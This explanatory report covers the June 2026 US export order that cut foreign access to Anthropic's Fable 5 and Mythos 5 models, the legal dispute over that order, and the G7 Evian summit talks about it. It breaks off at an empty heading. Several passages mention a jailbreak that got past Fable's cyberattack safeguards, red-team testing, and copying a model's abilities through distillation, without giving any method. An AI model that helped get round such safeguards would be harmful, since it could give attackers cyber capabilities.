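# The G7 as a forum for disputes over access to frontier AI models

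## What the G7 is and why access to AI models came before it

On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Users in the United States and allied countries lost access within hours. Three days later the leaders of the main allied countries met President Trump at the yearly summit of the Group of Seven (G7) in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains, where they discussed access to American AI models.

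### How the G7 works

The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part through the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. Six of the seven countries first met in November 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the Commission's president in 1977. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea. The seven economies produced about $55 trillion in 2025, roughly 45 per cent of world output, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

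No treaty created the G7, and it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The member holding the presidency does the work of a secretariat for a calendar year. It hosts the summit, organises and pays for the preparatory meetings, sets the agenda after consulting the others and decides which outside countries to invite. It may also call an emergency meeting. The presidency rotates in a fixed order, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The G7* gives as France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. The European Union never hosts. France held the presidency in 2026. The United States, which issued the June order, takes over in 2027 and will set that year's agenda.

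Most of the negotiating happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a sherpa, a personal representative who prepares the summit and its texts. France's sherpa is the president's diplomatic adviser. In 2026 the sherpas met at Versailles in January and at Aix-en-Provence in March, according to the G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*. France also ran seven tracks of ministers' meetings, including one for digital affairs, and almost 60 working groups. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and issued a declaration on technology, principles for protecting minors online and a paper on openness in AI.

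The American order came two weeks after that meeting, on the Friday evening before a summit that opened on Monday, and nobody had prepared a text on it. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt 2026), published on 13 June by two analysts at the University of Toronto, lists the goals that they and their colleagues had drawn from the French agenda and earlier commitments. The five digital goals covered safe and reliable AI, cooperation on assessing AI risks, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, energy for AI, and the protection of minors. None covered access to another member's models. One of the trade goals condemned "coercion through arbitrary export restrictions". That phrase was mainly about critical minerals, but an ally with a grievance about AI could have quoted it to Washington. The order had come too late for sherpas and ministers to take up the dispute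 in their usual preparations, so it could enter the summit only through conversation among those attending.

The presidency has some influence over who those people are. France invited companies to Evian as well as Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Eleven heads of AI firms, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were to attend, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'Making China the elephant in the room'*. Guests can argue their case and meet leaders in private, but they have no part in agreeing the G7's texts.

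Members agree those texts by consensus, so any one of them can keep a sentence out. When a member objects, the others have a few options. They can drop the subject, as they did in 2025 when they could not agree on a joint declaration on Ukraine. The host can publish a summary in its own name, as the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney did the same year. More unusually, they can name the dissenter, as they did in 2017 when their final communiqué singled out the United States for refusing to commit itself to the Paris climate agreement. In 2025 and 2026 they replaced the single communiqué with separate statements on subjects where all could agree. IDDRI, a French policy institute, counted nine such consensus documents at Evian. A member under criticism can accept any of these outcomes, since none of them obliges it to change its policy.

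G7 decisions are not legally binding, even when all members sign them. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says they still have considerable political effect because other countries and international organisations look to them. Their practical effect depends on what each member does under its own laws and with its own budget. Members have coordinated sanctions on Russia in this way, and in 2024 they agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion against the profits of frozen Russian assets. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also began as a G7 initiative, and since 2023 the group has maintained the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI. CFR notes that critics complain follow-through is often poor. No court enforces G7 decisions, and an ally that considers an American export order unfair cannot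 bring a case before the group, though it can try to persuade the United States there.

### Remote access and model weights

Whether a foreign user can suddenly lose access to an AI model depends on how the user obtained it. For practical purposes, a model is its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer or any government.

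Anthropic sells remote access to Fable and Mythos without handing out their weights. The customer sends a question or task over the internet, and the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls and returns an answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the customer never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. A power company in Lyon that had its own copy of a model could keep running it after the US government forbade further exports, but if it relied on Anthropic's servers, it would lose access once Anthropic closed the connection.

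Keeping a model's weights in the country only partly protects against misuse, because a remote user can still obtain a harmful answer, such as working code for a cyberattack. Remote users can also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, do this to its models. The Commerce Department therefore had a motive to control the service as well as the weights, but it was much less clear that it had the legal power to do so.

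### What an export control is

An export control forbids the sale or transfer of certain things to foreigners without a government licence. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips bound for China are the best-known example. These controls work best on objects that pass through a physical chokepoint, where officials can check serial numbers and inspect stocks. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises this point against applying them to software.

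The American rules have long covered "technology" as well as objects. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Such information can count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats the code as exported to the colleague's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is why an order about exports could extend to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

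BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a named export. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had used them before to stop sales of chips to China. According to S&P Global, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. One department can therefore cut off foreign customers on its own, and allied governments have no opportunity to object during the procedure.

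Remote access does not fit these categories well. Until June 2026, the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The June letter nevertheless treated use of the models as a controlled release, a reading that lawyers dispute.

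American policy kept changing after the summit. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to send these chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also removed model weights from the control list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), formally ending a Biden-era control that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

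### Who controls what

The June order formally involved only one department and one company, but it became an international matter because the company had customers in other countries. A control on goods stops future shipments but lets buyers keep what they have, whereas a control on a service also cuts off existing users. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in computer code, to selected organisations in more than 15 countries to check their own systems. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that these included organisations in health care, communications, power and water. Foreign customers have few substitutes at home. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, and nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in G7 countries in 2025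 were American, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index cited by Osmonbekov.

The home government, here the United States, controls permission and can impose a licence requirement, narrow it to certain users or lift it. Kessler defended the order by saying that it followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Rozenshtein summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. In that account, a company trusted by both sides had shown that a user could get round Fable's safeguards and obtain help amounting to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. If that is accurate, the government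 had a security reason to act quickly, and waiting for a summit would have left the danger in place. A long ban could also harm the United States by weakening foreign confidence in its whole AI industry.

The developer controls the servers, customer accounts and safeguards, and it knows more than any government about how its model behaves. It can repair a fault and choose how to comply with an order, but it cannot lawfully reopen access on its own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the weakness as narrow. It said the demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a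 statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Sacks and Anthropic thus disagree about how serious the fault was, a technical question that heads of government are poorly placed to judge at a summit.

Allied governments control neither the licence nor the servers, so they argue from mutual dependence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the company heads at Evian that European use of the best models served American interests too, because "our financial systems are interconnected", as The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported. On this argument, an attack on a European bank can reach an American one, and a bank without the best defensive tools is easier to attack. She did not dispute the need for caution, and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European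 Policy Studies, a research institute, was blunter. He told Osmonbekov that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that the order opened an era in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its allies.

The allies have less direct leverage. They can refuse to sign texts that Washington wants, regulate and buy in their own markets, and pay for alternatives at home, as the Commission proposes to do with large European computing centres. France could also use the G7 presidency. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw President Macron's call with a senior Chinese official before the summit as an attempt to remind the Trump administration that Europe had other partners. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations saw little room for the other G7 economies to play a driving role in AI because the United States and China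 lead the field, so she expected Washington to take little interest in G7 pledges to include developing economies.

### What the evidence has to settle

Foreign access could return only if the Commerce Department allowed it or a court set the order aside, and Anthropic then switched the models back on. The G7 could do none of this itself, so it can help in such a dispute only by influencing the people who can.

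The record of who raised the matter at Evian, and with whom, can show fairly directly whether the G7 can get a dispute discussed, even one that breaks out after the agenda is fixed. It is harder to show that the G7 can settle a dispute, because access might return soon after a summit for unrelated reasons, such as a repair to the safeguards or a bargain struck in Washington. Evidence of a settlement would have to connect something that allies said or offered to a decision by the American government. To prevent the next dispute, the G7 would need a text that covers access to models, that the United States accepts, and that members follow even when it is inconvenient.

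## How the United States stopped foreign access to two Anthropic models

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos went to a limited group of organisations with some of those safeguards lifted, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Anthropic had said Mythos was a danger to the public because it finds software flaws so well. Fable's safeguards were therefore the main thing preventing the general public from using those abilities.

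A week earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic told officials about Fable's release several times and heard no objection. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials nevertheless complained afterwards that the company had failed to "honor" the new order.

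The dispute began on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

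On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Early in the afternoon, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security concern, according to people briefed on the discussions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic asked what the concern was. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

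The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models completely, then turned to export law when Anthropic did not agree. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter would in effect take both models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On that account, the government cut off foreigners to get the models off the market altogether. Export law lets the Commerce Department control what foreigners receive, but not how Americans use an American product at home.

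### What the letter required

The order of 12 June was an is-informed letter to Anthropic from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, signed by Lutnick. Some accounts wrongly call it an executive order or a new law. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the letter's main demand was that Anthropic apply for a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply, but gave no reason for the restriction and no end date.

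The export rules define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Press reports that the government had restricted the models to US citizens were therefore slightly inaccurate, since green card holders could still use them. The letter also named deemed exports, so the restrictions extended to foreign persons living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own engineers.

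These terms still allowed Americans in the United States to use Fable, but they lost access too. Sorting users by nationality was hard, partly because a single business account may serve employees from many countries, and much of the traffic comes from software rather than from people typing into Anthropic's website. Companies build the model into their internal tools, sales platforms and coding software, which automatically send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that access through any of these routes could count as an export if the user was a foreign employee or contractor.

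Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but the law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that these would have had to cover every foreign national who used the models. Anthropic could also have built a system to check nationality, but that takes time, and the letter took effect at once. American users lost Fable largely because there was no time to build one. A month's warning might have let Anthropic keep at least its verified American customers connected. The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

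### The two legal grounds

The letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence service, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries.

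Either could apply only if export law covered the models. The letter classified them as technology, a category that covers only information needed for some other item, but Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify that item. The Biden administration's abandoned AI controls had covered model weights, so this was the first time the department had tried to control a model itself. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls, at least in theory.

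Even if the models are controlled technology, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe users' exchanges with Fable as a release, because users never see the model's weights or code.

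The department's earlier position that remote use of software is not an export rests on three advisory opinions that BIS issued in response to companies' questions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. The government could fairly say that nobody in 2014 was thinking of an online service that can write a working cyberattack. But the opinions depend on what the customer receives, and a Fable customer receives no more of the underlying program than a customer of online accounting software does.

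Commerce could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model more like a transfer of the technology itself. But the export rules leave object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, out of the definition of a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the human-readable source code. If that risk does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one.

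The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers the other reply. He thinks the government's authority is at least plausible on its face, and suggests that individual answers from the model might count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use something export law already controls, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the problem of release. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, whereas the letter restricted the models as a whole, even for summarising a contract or checking a spreadsheet. To defend so wide a ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which is the factual point in dispute.

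The letter had a stronger legal basis where it applied to foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein also points out that this part of the order could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault.

A separate difficulty is that the regulation concerns military-intelligence services in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied it worldwide and did not identify the military-intelligence use at issue. Commerce can answer that a Chinese service could reach Fable through a front company in Lisbon, which a rule for Chinese addresses alone would not stop. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department considered "diversion risks" before it readmitted some Mythos users on 26 June. Mayer Brown accepts that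 the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But diversion is possible from any country, and if that possibility is enough to justify a worldwide rule, the regulation's list of countries serves no purpose. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

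The statute has no such list of countries, but it does require a procedure. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. A private letter sent within a day of Amazon's warning is very unlikely to have gone through public notice. The regulation allows a quick private letter but applies to particular countries, while the statute could support a worldwide control but seems to require a slower, more public process. Neither ground, then, obviously supports a worldwide control imposed by a quick private letter.

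### The government's case

David Sacks mainly accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the fault or withdraw Fable. He also argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and was now putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access while it looked into the report.

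Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic controlled Mythos. According to the White House, they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to it. A source close to Anthropic confirmed a case involving a global telecoms company, but said that Anthropic had cut off the access without any threat. Albergotti, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the June order was issued partly because a China-linked group was suspected of having access. Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

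The administration also explained why it had singled out one company. Officials said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model that reached it would have to go through the government before release. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) makes a broader argument for acting early. A government cannot call back a dangerous capability once it has spread, he writes, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late.

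Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, gave the fullest official explanation at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on 14 July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Jassy's call had led to the order. Kessler would not confirm the call and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done the risk evaluation he relied on, he said that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

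Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary, because BIS handles is-informed letters differently from licence applications. This fits the letters' purpose of stopping risky exports before they happen. His answer does not settle whether the statute also cited in the letter required more.

Kessler also saw the letter as useful for the future. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. A developer that declines to take part therefore risks an export control, which makes the scheme much less voluntary than its text suggests. Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide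 standards. Asked whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

Kessler's account is hard to check. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Commerce had reviewed and tested Fable before the order and found no significant concerns. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Both reports may be true, since the first tests could have missed what Amazon found. But the government had less than a day between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, so any new tests that informed the order must have been quick. The same official said that in the following weeks the Center and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient. If so, government specialists as well as politicians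 thought there was a fault worth repairing.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied with the order the evening it arrived and disputed the reasons for it that night. In its statement, the company distinguished two kinds of jailbreak. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of a model's forbidden abilities, while a narrow one extracts some restricted information in particular circumstances. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had joined Anthropic in attacking Fable's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in all, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

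Anthropic never claimed that the safeguards were perfect, and it doubted that any developer could make them so. It expected narrow jailbreaks to occur and planned to contain them. It aimed to limit what they yielded, make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and monitor for attacks so that it could stop them quickly. To support this monitoring, it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

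Anthropic also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it said that public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match what the report described. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

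Others suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks said the two matters were unconnected, and Hegseth's reaction does not disprove this, since his department did not issue the letter.

Much of the technical argument between the two sides was about different things. Officials argued that no rival matched the underlying model's full capabilities, while Anthropic argued that any rival could supply what this particular bypass had obtained from it. Both claims can be correct, in which case whether the order was reasonable depends on whether the same method, pushed further, would have reached the abilities that only Mythos has. Amazon's report might help answer that, but Rasser observed in late July that the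 technical details remained unclear, as did whether any third party had validated them.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

The one legal challenge that might have tested the order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer. The American start-up sells litigation technology, has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to annul the order. In its complaint, the company said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It told the court that losing the model was eroding its viability as a business.

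Legion argued that neither the export statute nor any other law authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political weight. The Supreme Court's decision in February against Trump's emergency tariffs had strengthened that argument. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Legion dropped its suit, as its lawyers record in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never decided whether remote access to a model is an export, so the government can claim again that it is.

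Congress could settle the matter by legislation. On 12 January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS license remote access as it does exports when use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips over the internet because they are not allowed to buy them.

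The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law. The latest commentary, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still recommends changes to the Senate's version, which the institute thinks defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill does not prove that BIS lacked this power in June, because legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that are in doubt, and the brief refers to clarifying the bureau's authority. The bill would give allied users little protection. If it passed in roughly its present form, it would give the next order of this kind a better legal basis than the last one had.

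### How the order drew in the allies

Anthropic's foreign customers got no warning, although the company had an afternoon's notice before the letter came. Fable went offline at about 4 a.m. on Saturday, Paris time. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control.

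Allied governments had to piece together the reasons for the cutoff from Sacks's post on X, Anthropic's blog and anonymous press briefings. They could not tell from these whether their own hospitals and banks had been running something dangerous, or what would have to happen before access returned. Members of Congress did not know either, and in the House letter of 18 June they asked which criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement and who would decide.

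The letter made no exception for allies, so a user in London or Tokyo faced the same requirement as one in Beijing. Earlier is-informed letters on chips had generally targeted particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In practice, this letter affected allies more, because Anthropic already barred access from China. Its wording even covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards a few weeks earlier.

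Foreign users also had no procedure for contesting the decision. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, so only Anthropic could apply, and a hospital in Leeds or a bank in Milan could not ask Commerce for an exemption. Legion could at least go to court at home. On 3 August five senators asked the administration what notice and right of appeal affected companies would have in future, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They also asked how it would avoid disrupting users in allied countries. In June an allied government could do little except complain to Washington directly. Lutnick was about to travel to Evian with the president, where the other leaders could raise the decision with both men in person.

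## How the dispute was raised and discussed at the Evian summit

### What France had planned

AI was on the programme at Evian before the dispute began. On the morning of 12 June, hours before the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported that all three companies had confirmed their places on a guest list from the French presidential office. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was therefore already due to join the leaders when the US government barred Anthropic from selling its two best models abroad.

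The executives were to join the leaders for one session, a working lunch on the safe, fast and efficient deployment of AI. The G7 Research Group's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) lists the lunch at 12:30 on Wednesday 17 June, the last item before the summit closed at 14:30. French officials expected the talk to cover regulation, AI infrastructure and networks, according to Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety*. On 15 June, three days after the order, the French Foreign Ministry published a list of seven priorities in *G7* (2026). The list did not include access to AI models, and its only digital subject was the protection of children online.

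France kept its programme, but the order changed what people wanted to talk about. A lunch about spreading AI quickly and safely took place while the United States was keeping two leading models from all the other members. Western allies had realised that Washington could cut them off as abruptly as anyone else, and the order "loomed large" over the discussion, according to *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026).

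Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington to try to get the block reversed before the leaders met, according to Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026). Both models were still offline when the summit opened.

### From Carney's remarks to the opening dinner

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, spoke about the order in Ireland on Sunday 14 June, on his way to Evian. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but he added that countries would be at fault if they accepted it and did not diversify. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) also reports that Carney had talked with President Macron about AI for 45 minutes on Friday night. They may not yet have known of the order, which reached Anthropic at about 11:20 p.m. Paris time.

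Carney's wording let him complain about dependence without accusing either Trump or Anthropic. He stated the principle more firmly in a speech in Dublin, saying that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", as Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported. He expected AI to be a major subject at the leaders' dinner on Monday, but warned that nobody would hang up a "mission accomplished banner" afterwards. He had no separate meeting scheduled with Trump, even though the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico was up for renewal, so the group sessions were his best chance to raise the matter with the president.

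On the sidelines of the 15 June dinner, titled "Working together to address major international challenges", representatives of several countries discussed wider access to advanced models with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the letter to Anthropic. This account comes from one unnamed diplomatic source in a Reuters report, which Arab News published as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Three unnamed diplomatic sources in the report confirmed that the leaders were discussing a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access, and one of them said these could be countries or companies.

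A White House official did not deny the talks, telling Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on the security concerns about Anthropic's model. The allies had reached Lutnick, the official responsible for the order, within three days of its arrival, which would have been difficult through embassies over a weekend. No source has named the countries that approached him or reported his reply.

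Tuesday's sessions dealt with Ukraine, the Middle East and relations with developing countries. The two wars took up most of the leaders' time over the three days, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026). But the general mood helped the allies. Trump had left the previous year's summit halfway through, but at Evian diplomats were relieved to find him cooperative.

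The Europeans had also chosen a cautious approach. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported that they were expected to stay out of the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for Europe to count as a trusted partner. Trump had called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media, so asking him to let Anthropic off would have meant taking its side in an American political fight. By asking for trusted status instead, the Europeans could accept that the models were dangerous and argue only about who should have them. Unnamed diplomats tailored the argument to Washington, telling The National that if the aim was to stop China catching up, the United States should establish partners with whom it could exchange innovations.

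### Macron's meetings with the executives

Macron had also discussed options with Amodei and planned separate meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg cited an unnamed diplomat familiar with Macron's thinking, who said he intended to push for European access to the leading models.

These meetings followed the conventions of diplomacy between states. Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta each posing with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or chancellor would normally sit. Altman also held his own meetings with many of the heads of state and heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

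Macron had a practical reason to see Amodei, because any scheme to give selected foreign users access would depend on Anthropic's ability to tell its customers apart. The company had just shut out everyone because it could not do so in time, and only Anthropic could say how long a reliable check would take to build. The details of their discussion are not public.

### Who sat at the lunch

France invited twelve executives. Five represented American businesses: Altman, Amodei, Wang, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The other six G7 countries had one company each: Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. The twelfth executive represented Sarvam AI from India, which attended the summit as a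 guest country.

France does not appear to have explained why every member had a company there. Technical standing alone does not explain it, because Synthesia makes AI-generated video, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and neither offers anything comparable to Mythos. Having only American suppliers meet six governments that depended on them would have been awkward for the host. With a company from each country, every leader could present AI as partly a domestic industry, and the smaller companies got access to potential government customers. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the Associated Press that his company's aim at the G7 was to extend its partnerships on nationally controlled AI from Canada and Germany to all the members.

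Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Amodei sat next to Macron, according to Nusca's *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit* (2026). Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump brought cabinet members Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The allies were thus in the same room as Trump, the cabinet member who had received Amazon's warning about Fable, the one who had signed the order, and the head of the company that had to obey it.

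### What the companies asked for

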